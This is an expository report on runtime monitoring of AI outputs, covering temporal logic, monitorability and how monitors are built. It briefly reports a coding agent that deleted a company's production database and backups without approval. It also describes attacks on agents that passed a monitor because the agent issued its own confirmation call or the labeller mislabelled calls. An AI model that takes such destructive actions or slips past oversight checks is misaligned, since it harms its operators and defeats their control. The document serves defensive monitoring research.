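# Runtime monitoring of AI outputs with limited memory and time

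## What does it mean to monitor an AI system's output while it is being produced?

Runtime monitoring means checking a computer system against a stated rule while the system runs. The research field, runtime verification, took its name from a 2001 workshop and developed around ordinary software. At NASA's Ames Research Center, for example, Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu looked for errors in Java programs by analysing single runs. A runtime monitor for AI reads a model's output, such as the words of an answer, calls to external tools or decisions on loan applications, and reports a breach of the rule as soon as it occurs.

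Unlike an auditor with a complete log, a runtime monitor has limited memory and time. Its memory is fixed even though the output may go on indefinitely, and its answer is most useful before the output takes effect.

### Two running examples

A monitor can check the rule that an AI agent, a language model that can call tools such as a mailbox or a database, may delete an object only after someone has approved that deletion. According to the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups on 24 April 2026 with a single call to its cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives his account and identifies the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reports that no confirmation prompt appeared before the deletion,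 and the founder concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, are "advisory, not enforcing". A monitor for the deletion rule would have flagged the call if it could see it, but could have prevented the deletion only if the call had to wait for the monitor's result.

The other example is a language model that writes JSON, a text format programs use to exchange data. Curly braces enclose objects, square brackets enclose lists, and either can sit inside the other to any depth. Every closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open, and no bracket may remain open when the text ends. Checking this rule takes more memory than checking the one about deletions, even though it looks simpler.

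### Traces, properties and verdicts

An *event* is one unit of output, such as a token (the word fragment a language model emits at each step), a tool call or a decision. A *trace* is the sequence of events a system produces, and a *prefix* is the part of the trace seen so far. A *property* is a rule about traces, defined mathematically as the set of all traces that obey it. A *verdict* is the monitor's result for a prefix.

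Yes and no are not enough as verdicts, because a prefix has a future. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, gave the definition that most later work uses. On a given prefix the verdict is

- satisfied, if every possible continuation obeys the property;
- violated, if no possible continuation obeys it;
- inconclusive in all other cases.

If an agent has neither received an approval nor deleted anything, a monitor with two verdicts would presumably return yes. It would return the same verdict after an approval arrived, even though a breach is possible before the approval and ruled out afterwards, at least for that object. The definition also makes the two conclusive verdicts final and requires the monitor to give them as soon as an event settles the question. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) applies the same three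 verdicts to language models.

Researchers call a property monitorable if, whatever the output so far, a monitor could still reach a conclusive verdict. Some properties do not meet this condition. In a separate sense, "monitorability" means how much a model's written reasoning reveals about its behaviour.

### A few operators from temporal logic

Rules about the order of events can be ambiguous in English. For example, if someone approves a deletion and then withdraws the approval, it is unclear whether the agent has met the condition "only after approval". In temporal logic, a formal language for such rules, the rule's author has to decide which meaning is intended. The best-known form is linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula combines simple facts, each true or false at a given event, with "not", "and", "or", "implies" and a few temporal operators.

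| Operator | It holds at an event if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| next p | p holds at the following event | after the red light, the very next action is to stop |
| always p | p holds now and at every later event | always (red light implies stop) |
| eventually p | p holds now or at some later event | a booking eventually succeeds |
| p until q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every event before that | no new threads until the program has initialised |
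| p weak until q | the same, except that q may never come if p holds for ever | no booking before a distance check |
| once p | p holds now or held at some earlier event | this object once received approval |
| p since q | q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every event after that | no withdrawal since the approval |

The operators "once" and "since" refer to what happened before an event, and the other operators refer to what happens after it. The first kind is convenient for a monitor because it has only the past to work with. Written with "once", the deletion rule is: for every object o, always (delete(o) implies once approved(o)). *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) states nearly the same rule for irreversible actions in general. Under the deletion rule, a withdrawn approval still counts. An author who wants withdrawals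 to matter has to replace "once approved(o)" with "not withdrawn(o) since approved(o)".

To check a rule "for every object", a monitor has to track each object separately. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent that must check the distance before it books a trip and may not book flights shorter than 500 km. The monitor follows each pair of cities separately, so a check of Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal, and one short route does not rule out all flights.

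### The monitor as a state machine

A *monitor* is a program that reads a trace one event at a time, updates its state and gives a verdict. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, defines it for AI agents as a tuple ⟨Q, q₀, Σ, V, δ, λ⟩ with these parts:

- Q, the set of states, and q₀, the state in which the monitor starts;
- Σ, the input alphabet, meaning all observations that can arrive;
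- V, the set of verdicts;
- δ, the update function, which takes the current state and a new observation and returns the next state;
- λ, the verdict function, which assigns a verdict (or none yet) to each state.

The update function has no access to earlier parts of the trace, so the state must already contain anything about the past that affects a later verdict. The number of states is therefore a measure of the monitor's memory.

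For the deletion rule and a single object, the monitor needs only three states: waiting, cleared and breached. It starts in waiting. An approval moves it to cleared, and a deletion without approval moves it to breached. After either move, it stays in that state. Kekatos and colleagues describe a recorded run of four tool calls that shows how the monitor works.

| Tool call | Fact that reaches the monitor | State afterwards | Verdict |
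|---|---|---|---|
| `search_db` | none | waiting | inconclusive |
| `read` | none | waiting | inconclusive |
| `confirm_for_deletion` | approved | cleared | satisfied |
| `delete` | delete | cleared | satisfied |

The verdict changes to satisfied one event before the deletion, because after an approval no continuation can break the rule for this object. If `delete` had come third, the monitor would have moved from waiting to breached and stayed there whatever followed. Bauer and colleagues derive the same three states for the rule that no thread in a C++ program may start before initialisation is complete.

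This run, however, comes from STAC, a collection made up entirely of recorded attacks on agents, and the confirmation was one of the agent's own tool calls. The state machine passed an attack even though it applied the formula correctly.

With many objects, the monitor effectively needs one copy of the machine for each, so its memory grows with the number of objects it has to remember. The overall verdict can never become "satisfied" as long as an unapproved object may still appear.

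The JSON rule needs a different kind of state. After `{"items": [1, 2`, the monitor has to store the fact that a brace and then a square bracket are open, in that order. If the next character is `}`, the verdict is violated, because the square bracket should close first. If the text instead continues with `]}` and ends, the verdict is satisfied. No fixed number of states is enough for all documents, because the list of open brackets grows with the depth of nesting, which has no limit.

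### From raw output to facts

The state machine reads facts such as "approved" and "delete", but an AI system produces text and tool calls, so a component called the *labeller* converts the output into facts. Alamdari and colleagues define the labeller as a function from the history of inputs and outputs to the set of facts that hold at the latest step. They count almost anything that can do this as a labeller, including a classifier, a unit test, human feedback or another language model. The labeller often needs the history to interpret the latest output. In JSON, for example, a bracket inside a quoted string is ordinary text, so the labeller has to keep track of whether a string is open. A single token may also contain several brackets or none.

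Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor never gives a wrong conclusive verdict, provided that the labeller assigns every relevant fact and no false one. In practice, a labeller can fall far short of this condition. The one used by Kekatos and colleagues, which sorted tool calls by keyword, made two kinds of error. It treated the string "ack" as a sign of approval, but the string also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. It also labelled some calls that only read data as approvals or payments. Correcting the two errors raised the share of successful attacks that the monitor flagged in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, from 61.6% to 70.1%.

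Even a faultless labeller can discard too much. According to Ferrando, the monitor still has enough information exactly when any two prefixes that look the same after labelling have the same correct answer. If the labeller drops the names of objects, an approval for one file looks like an approval for another, and no monitor that relies on that labeller can tell them apart, however much memory it has. Filtering can also distort time. For example, if an approval expires after six events and the labeller leaves out routine diagnostic events, an old approval looks recent.

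The deletion example also requires deciding what counts as an approval and whether "delete" means a request or a completed deletion. Ferrando holds that a model's statement that an action is approved is no evidence of approval, which must come from a source the model does not control. By that standard, the confirmation in the STAC run should not have counted. The difference between a request and a completed deletion matters because the object stays intact if the surrounding software refuses the request. Sometimes the information a rule needs is absent. The AgentDojo recordings, for example, contain no approval events, so the rule flags every risky call, as Kekatos and colleagues point out, and a list of forbidden keywords would do the same.

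### Tokens, tool calls and repeated decisions

Tokens arrive quickly, and a single token seldom means much, so the designer can choose a larger unit as the event to monitor. Alamdari and colleagues suggest treating each sentence as one output, and the survey *SoK* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, a system that labels whole messages in a conversation.

Tool calls arrive less often than tokens, and each may have consequences outside the computer. They also come with a function name and arguments, which makes the labeller's work easier. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a monitor that appends a proposed call to the trace and checks whether the longer trace still follows rules such as requiring the user to log in before certain calls. A language model writes its tool calls token by token, as Anand and colleagues note, so a monitor with access to the token stream can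 act on a call before the model has finished writing it.

A bank's loan-approval software produces a third kind of stream, in which no single event breaks the rule, because fairness between two groups of applicants depends on rates. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes monitors that give, after every decision, a numerical estimate of how biased the system has been so far, with an error bound that tightens as the sequence grows. Researchers have usually assessed fairness once, on a fixed dataset, and Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that this misses systems whose outcomes and surroundings change over time. There is also a legal motive, since *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) connects such monitoring with the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. The temporal operators above cannot express this kind of fairness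 rule. As *SoK* observes of a similar case, plain past-time logic has no arithmetic and cannot express a bound on a rate over a rolling window. That requires a language with numerical operations, or a workaround that encodes the counts in a finite number of states.

### Memory, computation and delay

Bauer and colleagues remark that the resources needed to run a monitor matter because it is part of the live system, while those needed to generate it hardly matter because this is done only once. For AI output, it helps to divide the running requirements into three budgets. *Memory* is what the monitor and its labeller keep between events. *Computation per event* is the work of labelling one event and updating the state. *Delay before release* is how long the output is held until the monitor gives a verdict.

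A monitor can use little of one resource and a lot of another. The three-state machine for deletions uses almost no memory, and each update is a table lookup, but if a large language model labels the events, each event requires running that model. A filter that collects fifty tokens and scans them together saves computation but can't check the first token until the fiftieth arrives.

Amazon's Bedrock model service shows the effect of the delay budget. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, a manual page for the service's filters, describes two settings. In the default, synchronous setting, which this report calls inline monitoring, the filter holds back one or more chunks of the answer until it has scanned them. In the asynchronous setting, the user receives each chunk immediately, and the filter blocks later chunks if it finds something inappropriate, though the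 user may already have read the inappropriate text. Ferrando's design for agents allows either setting for each monitor and adds a deadline for the verdict.

For a trace of length n, a budget is constant, written O(1), if it stays below a fixed limit however large n gets. It is logarithmic, or O(log n), if each doubling of n adds a fixed amount, and linear, or O(n), if it grows in proportion to n. A monitor needs constant memory to store a flag for one approval, logarithmic memory to count loan decisions (about 20 bits for a million decisions), and linear memory to keep a full copy of the output.

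### Model checking, testing and offline checks

Model checking examines all possible executions of a system and can show that none of them breaks the rule. It needs a precise model of the system, and the number of states to explore often becomes unmanageable. Runtime verification checks only whether one observed trace belongs to the set of allowed traces, so it can deal with black boxes, as Bauer and colleagues stress. Language models are an obvious example. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues that formally verifying them before deployment is impractical because their internal reasoning is opaque and their developers keep changing them. Anyone who runs one can still observe its output. However, finding no violation in one run does not show that later runs will be free of violations.

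Testing, like monitoring, examines individual runs, but a tester chooses the inputs in advance, ideally to provoke failures, and compares the results with the expected ones. A monitor has to work with whatever inputs users or attackers supply. The two overlap in the test oracle, a program that watches a system under test and checks its behaviour against several properties. Bauer and colleagues regard it as essentially a monitor.

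Everything so far concerns *online* monitoring, in which the monitor reads the trace as it grows. An *offline* check runs on a complete recording. Any online monitor also works offline, as Alamdari and colleagues note, because it can read the recording one event at a time. An offline check cannot run online if it reads the recording twice or uses a later event to interpret an earlier one. Kekatos and colleagues worked entirely offline. They replayed published recordings through an existing monitor, MonPoly, without running an agent, so that every version of a rule was tested on the same behaviour. Such a replay cannot measure how an agent would have reacted if a monitor had stopped it halfway.

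## Which properties can be decided from the part of the output seen so far?

Unlike a monitor that checks a recording, a live monitor must give its verdict before the rest of the trace exists. Even with unlimited memory and computing time and a faultless labeller, it can never reach a verdict on some rules. On others, it can reach only one kind of verdict, either that the rule was satisfied or that it was violated.

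### Good and bad prefixes

The theory starts from traces that never end, which suits an agent left running better than it suits a single reply. Kupferman and Vardi call a prefix *good* for a property if every infinite continuation of it obeys the property, and *bad* if none does. Bauer and colleagues give good prefixes the verdict "satisfied" and bad prefixes the verdict "violated".

The verdicts on the parts of a rule do not determine the verdict on the whole. Before any event arrives, "eventually a" and "eventually not a" are both inconclusive, but "eventually a, or eventually not a" is already satisfied, because a must be either true or false at the first event. "Eventually b, or eventually not c" also joins two inconclusive parts, but it is still inconclusive. Bauer and colleagues concluded that the three-valued logic could not be defined part by part, as ordinary LTL is. Amjad, van Glabbeek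 and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, show that it can be. They attach two sets of traces to each formula, those that establish it and those that refute it, and combine the sets instead of the verdicts. For an "or", they join the sets of traces that establish each part, then add the prefixes that establish the whole without establishing either part. They treat "inconclusive" as the absence of a truth value so far, rather than as a third truth value.

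### Safety, co-safety and liveness

A property is a *safety property* if every trace that violates it has a finite bad prefix. The deletion rule is an example, since the first unapproved deletion completes a bad prefix. A property is a *co-safety property* if every trace that satisfies it has a finite prefix that already guarantees satisfaction. An example is "a booking eventually succeeds". The negation of a safety property is a co-safety property, and vice versa.

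Safety properties can have good prefixes too. Once an agent receives approval to delete an object, for example, it can no longer break the deletion rule for that object. The rule is still not a co-safety property, because an agent that never receives approval and never deletes anything obeys the rule, but no prefix establishes that it will.

Grigore Roşu proves in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* that the safety properties are exactly those of the form "always P", where P depends only on what has happened up to the current event. For example, "always (delete implies once approved)" is a safety property because it already has this form.

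Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, a *liveness* property has no bad prefixes, meaning that any output seen so far can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. A monitor can therefore never report a violation of a liveness property, but it can confirm that some liveness properties hold. For example, it can confirm "a booking eventually succeeds" as soon as a booking goes through.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is a safety property combined with a liveness property, and Amjad and colleagues prove it again using good prefixes. For example, the safety part of "no booking until a distance check" is the same rule with "weak until", and the liveness part is "a distance check eventually happens". A monitor can catch an agent that books too early, but not one that puts off the check forever.

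Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, prove that every property has a closest safety approximation with exactly the same bad prefixes, and a closest co-safety approximation with exactly the same good prefixes. Someone who cares only about violations can therefore monitor the safety approximation instead of the original property without losing anything.

### What "monitorable" requires

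Pnueli and Zaks call a property monitorable after a prefix u if some finite continuation of u leads to a good or a bad prefix. Bauer and colleagues follow the usual reading of this definition, in which a property is monitorable if this condition holds for every prefix. They call a prefix *ugly* if no finite continuation of it leads to a verdict.

Every safety property passes the test, because a verdict can be reached from any prefix u. If no continuation of u breaks the rule, u is already good. If some continuation breaks it, that continuation turns bad after finitely many events, because the rule is a safety property. The same argument works for co-safety properties, with good and bad swapped.

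Some monitorable properties are neither safety nor co-safety properties. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) uses the rule "failure never occurs, and success eventually occurs". A trace with neither success nor failure breaks this rule but has no bad prefix, so the rule is not a safety property. A trace with one success and no failures obeys the rule but has no good prefix, since a failure may still come, so the rule is not a co-safety property either. It is still monitorable, because a failure after any prefix shows that the rule is broken. Bauer and colleagues give another example, "(p or q) until r, or always p", and use the result to correct what they call a popular belief, that monitoring suits only safety properties.

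Combining monitorable properties with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another monitorable property. For "P and Q", any prefix can be extended until P has a verdict, and then further until Q has one, which also gives a verdict on the combination. This argument works only for finitely many properties. "The agent sends at least i status reports" is monitorable for each number i, but together these properties require infinitely many reports, which no prefix can establish or refute.

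A property can be monitorable even if a monitor can never report a violation of it. Amjad and colleagues show this by taking a property, adding a new event to the alphabet, and accepting any trace that contains that event. The resulting property is always monitorable, because the new event can always come next and settle the verdict. One example is "every request is eventually answered, unless the user ends the session". A monitor for this property can only give the verdict "satisfied", and only when the user ends the session, so it can never report an unanswered request.

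### "Every request is eventually answered"

Without the escape clause, no prefix of the trace is enough to decide this rule. The proof considers two possible continuations of an arbitrary prefix u.

1. After u, the system produces nothing but answers. Every request in u then has an answer after it, and no new request arrives. The rule holds, so u is not bad.
2. After u, nothing but requests arrives. None of them ever gets an answer. The rule fails, so u is not good.

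Since u could be any prefix, every prefix is inconclusive. Even if a request has waited for a million events, the next event may answer it. Amjad and colleagues conclude that no runtime monitor will be useful for this rule.

A limit on the wait makes violations detectable. Suppose the rule is "every request gets an answer within the next k events". A trace breaks it only if some request at position i has no answer at positions i+1 to i+k. Nothing after position i+k can repair the failure, so the prefix up to that point is bad. With k = 3 and a request at event 10, the monitor reports a violation at event 13 if events 11, 12 and 13 contain no answer. Since every violation has a bad prefix, the rule is a safety property. The monitor never reports "satisfied", because another request can always arrive and go unanswered, so it stays inconclusive indefinitely on a system that always answers in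 time.

The limit also makes the rule stricter. An answer at event 14 satisfies the original rule but breaks the limited one, so anyone who meant "eventually" with no limit will see false alarms. Most people who write "eventually" for an AI agent probably have some limit in mind, and they have to state it to write the limited rule.

RV-LTL, a variant of the logic, leaves the rule unchanged and gives provisional verdicts, computed as if the trace had ended at the current event. The verdict is "presumably violated" if a request is still open and "presumably satisfied" otherwise. Amjad and colleagues object that such verdicts can be arbitrary. If a light flashes on and off forever, the property "the light is on infinitely often" is presumably satisfied when the light was on at the last observation and presumably violated when it was off.

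### Outputs that end

A language model ends its reply with a special token. Nothing follows that token, so every rule then gets a verdict. For example, "every request is eventually answered" is violated if a request is still open at that point and satisfied otherwise. For single replies, the classification therefore only distinguishes rules by whether they can get a verdict before the last token.

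A monitor for the JSON rule can report a mismatched bracket immediately, but it can report a missing one only at the end of the output, because the model can still supply it until then. The monitor also has to wait until the end to confirm that the rule is satisfied, since a stray closing bracket may follow a document that looks finished. A verdict at the end is early enough if the software holds back the reply until it is complete, but too late if an agent's tool calls have already taken effect.

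Some traces stop without any marker, for instance when an agent's process crashes or a connection drops. Aceto and colleagues study this harder case, in which a trace may be finite or infinite and the monitor gets no notice that it has ended. They prove that a monitor can catch every violation and every satisfaction of a rule only if all traces obey the rule or none do. The empty trace may be the complete output, so a monitor that misses nothing has to give a verdict before the first event. Verdicts are final and every trace begins with the empty trace, so that verdict applies to every trace. Even for "the first event is a search", no monitor can catch every violation and every satisfaction, although on endless traces the first event always decides the rule. A designer can avoid the problem by having the surrounding software report a crash or a timeout as an event.

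### What a monitor can guarantee

Aceto and colleagues noticed that published definitions of "monitorable" disagree, and that few specify what the monitor guarantees. They arrange the possible guarantees in a hierarchy, where stronger guarantees are possible for fewer rules. The table shows the highest level each example reaches.

| Level | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| sound | no verdict is ever wrong | every request is eventually answered |
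| informative | sound, and at least one trace gets a verdict | the session opens with a search and a booking follows eventually, or it opens with a subscription and updates keep coming for ever |
| persistently informative | sound, and after every prefix a verdict is still possible | failure never occurs, and success eventually occurs |
| partially complete | sound, and every violation gets a verdict, or every satisfaction does | no deletion without approval |
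| complete | sound, and every violation and every satisfaction gets a verdict | the first event is a search (only if traces cannot stop unannounced) |

Soundness alone is of little use, since a monitor that never gives a verdict is sound for every rule. The second and third levels correspond to two readings of Pnueli and Zaks's definition. One requires that a verdict be possible after some prefix, and the other requires this after every prefix. Partial completeness corresponds to safety and co-safety. The violation half of partial completeness is the guarantee that matters for catching breaches by an AI system. Persistently informative monitoring is not enough, because the monitor for answered requests with the end-of-session clause is persistently informative but never reports a breach.

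The either/or rule in the table has the same form as an example in *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021). If the session opens with a search, a later booking gives the verdict "satisfied", but if it opens with a subscription, no verdict is possible. Developers usually discard such rules, but Ferrando and Cardoso propose monitoring them anyway and stopping once the monitor enters a state from which no verdict is reachable. They illustrate this with a rover that inspects a nuclear facility, where running the monitor past that point would waste scarce memory and computing power. Ciccone and colleagues get the same effect by running monitors for the two approximations side by side. Monitoring can stop when the safety monitor has ruled out a violation and the co-safety monitor has ruled out a satisfaction.

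Amjad and colleagues add a simpler way to understand several of these levels. For a given property, they consider the set of all traces that never get a verdict.

- If some trace lies outside this set, the property is weakly monitorable, which matches "informative" in the table.
- If no prefix forces a trace into the set, the property is monitorable in Bauer and colleagues' sense.
- If the set is empty, every trace gets a verdict, and the property is both safety and co-safety.

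Their results hold for infinite traces. They suspect that most classes shrink when traces may end, but they don't work out the details. They checked every definition and proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, using more than 2,900 lines of proof script. Such checks matter in this field because Aceto and colleagues report serious errors in frequently cited definitions of monitorability, including a false claim of a match with safety and co-safety.

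### Assumptions about the system

So far the monitor has had to allow for every conceivable continuation, including many that the system could never produce. In *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, Henzinger and Saraç let the monitor rule some of these out by using an assumption A, a set of traces that includes every trace the system can produce. A property is monitorable under A if every finite prefix of a trace in A has a finite continuation within A after which the traces in A that begin this way either all satisfy the property or all violate it.

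The main example shows how violations of the rule about answered requests can become detectable. Suppose the system has a known fault that makes it stop answering permanently if a second request arrives before it has answered the first. Two requests in a row then prove a violation, because every continuation that would satisfy the rule lies outside A.

A cap on output length is a more ordinary assumption. If the serving software cuts off every reply after N tokens, every rule gets a verdict by token N. The cap can also make earlier verdicts possible. Suppose that 25 brackets are open after character 3,980 of a JSON document. Without a cap, this prefix is inconclusive. But if the document may have at most 4,000 characters, only 20 remain, and closing the brackets takes at least 25. A monitor that knows the cap can therefore report at character 3,980 that the document will be invalid.

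A verdict reached this way is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. If an operator raises the cap to 8,000 characters without updating the monitor, the monitor will reject documents that end correctly. A cap is still a comparatively safe assumption because software enforces it. Assuming that the model always answers eventually is riskier, because this is only hoped for and is the very behaviour the monitor was meant to check. Henzinger and Saraç prove that every property is monitorable under some assumption, so the existence of a suitable assumption is not evidence that a real system meets it.

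Stronger assumptions can make a monitorable rule unmonitorable. With no assumptions, the rule "the agent never deletes anything, and from some point on it only idles" is monitorable, since a deletion would settle it. If a permission system makes deletion impossible, the system is safer but the rule is no longer monitorable, because only a deletion could have settled it and no prefix can show whether the agent will idle for good. Henzinger and Saraç show that this cannot happen to safety and co-safety properties, which keep their status under any stronger assumption.

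Uncertainty about which assumption holds can also prevent a monitor from reaching a verdict. In another of their examples, the same event proves that the rule holds under one assumption and that it fails under the other. If the monitor is told only that one of the two assumptions is true, it cannot determine from the event whether the rule holds.

### Rules that compare several outputs

Some rules, called *hyperproperties*, concern more than one trace. For example, no single loan application can break the rule "Two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name must get the same decision." Many rules about confidentiality and privacy are hyperproperties.

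The loan rule must hold for every pair of traces. A monitor can refute it by observing two traces that together violate it, but cannot confirm it from any number of traces, because the next pair may violate it.

Rules of the form "for every run there is another run such that ..." are even harder to decide. For example, suppose each event records a secret bit and whatever an outsider can see. A confidentiality rule might require every run to have a partner, another possible run with the opposite secret bits and the same visible events, so that the outsider can't tell which one took place. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, prove that a monitor can never reach a verdict on rules like this. Whatever finite collection of runs it has seen, the system may be capable of every conceivable run, so that each run has a partner and the rule holds. But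 all runs may instead carry the same secret bit at some later step, so that no run has a partner and the rule fails. The theorem covers rules that compare the two runs event by event, and it applies exactly when every event has some possible partner and at least one event cannot be its own partner.

Knowledge of the system can help here too. Stucki and colleagues study data minimisation, the principle in EU data protection law that a program should collect only data it uses. A program that asks for income and marital status but ignores marital status violates this principle. An outside observer can't establish the violation from two runs that differ only in marital status and give the same result, because marital status might matter in some other case. A monitor that can analyse the program's code can rule out such cases and report the violation. This analysis doesn't always succeed, so their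 monitor sometimes reaches no verdict. The method also seems better suited to the ordinary code around a language model than to the opaque model itself.

### Safety rules that no program can check

Every violation of a safety property shows in a finite prefix, but recognising the violation may require a computation that no program can perform. Roşu proves this with traces made of ones and zeros. Given any set S of natural numbers, a trace is acceptable if it consists of ones for ever, or if it starts with k ones and a zero, where k belongs to S, and then continues in any way. This is a safety property because, if a trace contains a zero, the prefix up to the first zero determines whether the trace is acceptable.

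Consider the property that if a zero appears, the number of ones before the first zero belongs to a set S. To monitor it, a program counts the ones and, at the first zero, checks whether the count is in S. A working monitor could also be used to test whether a number k is in S, by feeding it k ones and a zero and seeing whether it reports a violation, so monitoring the property is as hard as deciding membership in S. That can be arbitrarily hard, and no algorithm can do it if S is, for example, the set of code numbers of programs that halt on every input. There are as many safety properties as real numbers but only as many programs as natural numbers, so almost all safety properties have no monitor that a computer could run.

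The same barrier could arise for a coding agent with the rule "never start a script that would run for ever". The whole script is in the prefix when the agent starts it, but no monitor can recognise every such script, because that would solve the halting problem. A monitor can check the rule "never start a script that runs for more than ten seconds", but this rule also forbids slow scripts that would have finished, much as the limit of k events forbids late answers. Rules written in LTL over facts that the labeller can supply never meet this barrier, because each has a finite state machine that gives the right verdict on every prefix.

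## How is a monitor built from a written specification?

A program can construct the state machine for an LTL rule from the rule's formula. Researchers call this monitor synthesis. The method depends mostly on whether the formula refers to the past or to the future.

### One bit for each past operator

Formulas about the past are easier to monitor. An example is the stricter deletion rule, under which a revoked approval no longer counts: "always (delete implies (not revoked since approved))".

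Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002), start from the observation that the value of a past operator depends only on the current event and on values one event earlier. For "since" the update is

`now(a since b) = b or (a and previous(a since b))`

"a since b" holds if b holds at this event, or if a holds at this event and "a since b" held at the previous one. At the first event there is no previous value, so the formula holds only if b does.

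The generator turns a formula into a short program that computes every subformula at each event, starting with the smallest. The deletion rule has six subformulas: delete, approved, revoked, "not revoked", the "since" formula and the whole implication. The table shows how the program processes four events.

| Event | not revoked | "since" before the event | "since" after the event | delete implies "since" |
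|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | true | none | true | true |
| read | true | true | true | true |
| revoke | false | true | false | true |
| delete | true | false | false | false |

The revocation sets the stored bit to false, and only a new approval could set it back to true. The deletion then makes the implication false, so the monitor reports a violation. The same four events would pass under the weaker rule, which uses "once approved" instead of the "since" formula.

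A direct implementation stores the old and new values of all six subformulas, which takes 12 bits. The next update uses only one old value for each temporal operator, so Havelund and Roşu cut the memory to one bit per temporal operator, which is one bit in total for this formula. The work per event is proportional to the length of the formula. Neither the memory nor the work per event depends on the length of the trace.

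The monitor spends most of its time evaluating the basic facts, so the generator also arranges the tests to skip facts that cannot change the result. While the stored bit is false, the monitor does not need the fact "revoked". While the bit is true, it needs the fact "approved" only if the same event contains a revocation. If the labeller is a language model, this could save a model call on most events.

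Small choices in the definitions can change the verdict. If a single message both approves a deletion and revokes the approval, the "since" formula treats the object as approved. Havelund and Roşu also define an interval operator, written [approved, revoked), which treats it as not approved because it rules out even a revocation in the same event as the approval. Their pseudocode uses the first event only to set the initial bits and tests the rule from the second event onwards. Unless the implementer adds a test, the monitor will not report an unapproved deletion that is the agent's first action.

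The program also checks each event separately. After the unapproved deletion, the next harmless event makes the implication true again, so a monitor for the whole rule needs one more bit to record that a breach has occurred. The program never gives the verdict "satisfied", even when no later events can break the rule.

### From a future-time formula to a state machine

Bauer and colleagues give a six-step construction that works for any future-time LTL formula and produces all three verdicts. It uses Büchi automata, which are state machines for endless traces. A Büchi automaton may have several moves for the same event, and it accepts a trace if some sequence of moves passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

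1. Take the formula and its negation.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton. One accepts exactly the traces that obey the rule, and the other exactly the traces that break it.
3. For each state of each automaton, test whether the automaton could accept any endless trace from there. This is the emptiness test.
4. Turn both into ordinary automata for finite prefixes, in which the accepting states are those that passed the test. The first now accepts a prefix if some continuation obeys the rule, and the second accepts it if some continuation breaks the rule.
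5. Make both automata deterministic, so that each event allows exactly one move. A state of the new automaton is the set of all states in which the old one could be.
6. Run the two side by side as a single machine, and merge states that lead to the same verdicts whatever follows.

The verdict is "violated" when the automaton for the rule rejects the prefix, "satisfied" when the automaton for its negation rejects it, and "inconclusive" when both accept. For "no deletion until approval", both accept until either event occurs. After an approval, nothing can break the rule any more, so the automaton for the negation has no live state left. After an unapproved deletion, the automaton for the rule has no live state left. Merging leaves three states: waiting (inconclusive), cleared (satisfied) and breached (violated).

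Steps 2 and 5 can each make the machine exponentially larger. In step 2, a state records which parts of the formula still have to come true, so a formula of length n may need about 2ⁿ states. In step 5, each state is a set of those states, and there can be 2 to the power of 2ⁿ such sets. Kupferman and Vardi proved that this doubly exponential growth is unavoidable for some formulas.

For example, suppose an agent receives access codes of k bits, and its first login must use a code that it has already received. The formula's length grows only in proportion to k, because it requires that some event before the first login delivered a code that matches the login code at each of the k bits. But the monitor must keep track of exactly which codes have arrived before login. There are 2ᵏ possible codes, and any subset of them may have arrived. With k = 5, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, subsets,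 and each needs its own state. The monitor can store its current state in 32 bits, but a table of all the transitions would have billions of rows.

Past-time monitors cannot avoid this, because they need a longer formula instead. A monitor with one bit per temporal operator has at most 2ᵐ states for m operators, so a past-time formula for the five-bit rule needs at least 32 operators. Bauer and colleagues make the general point that methods with better bounds cannot express some LTL properties, need longer formulas for them, or do more computation at runtime.

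The worst case seems rare in practice. Bauer and colleagues tried their method on the 97 usable LTL formulas in a public collection of specifications, from which Dwyer and colleagues had derived common patterns such as "P must always precede Q". For 54 of the formulas, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula, and almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. Each of the other 43 produced a single-state monitor whose verdict is always "inconclusive", as does the rule "every request is eventually answered". In that sample, monitor size was a much smaller obstacle than rules that no prefix can settle. But the specifications came from conventional concurrent systems, and the mix of rules for AI agents may be different.

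A designer can also leave out step 5. The monitor then stores the set of states each automaton could currently be in and updates that set at every event. This avoids building the huge table but requires more computation per event. Bauer and colleagues implemented this version too, but found that the finished, minimised machine was always smaller than the two Büchi automata together.

### Rewriting the formula at every event

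*Formula progression* works without an automaton by replacing the formula after each event with one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. A basic fact becomes true or false, and "next p" becomes p. "p until q" becomes "q, or (p and (p until q))", where the monitor evaluates the first q and the first p at the current event and keeps the final "p until q" for later. This rule mirrors the update for "since".

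For example, the formula "always (delete implies eventually logged)" stays the same after an event other than a deletion. A deletion turns it into "eventually logged, and always (delete implies eventually logged)". When the log entry arrives, the first part becomes true and the original formula remains. If a second deletion comes before the log entry, it adds another "eventually logged". The monitor has to remove such duplicates, or the formula will grow with the trace.

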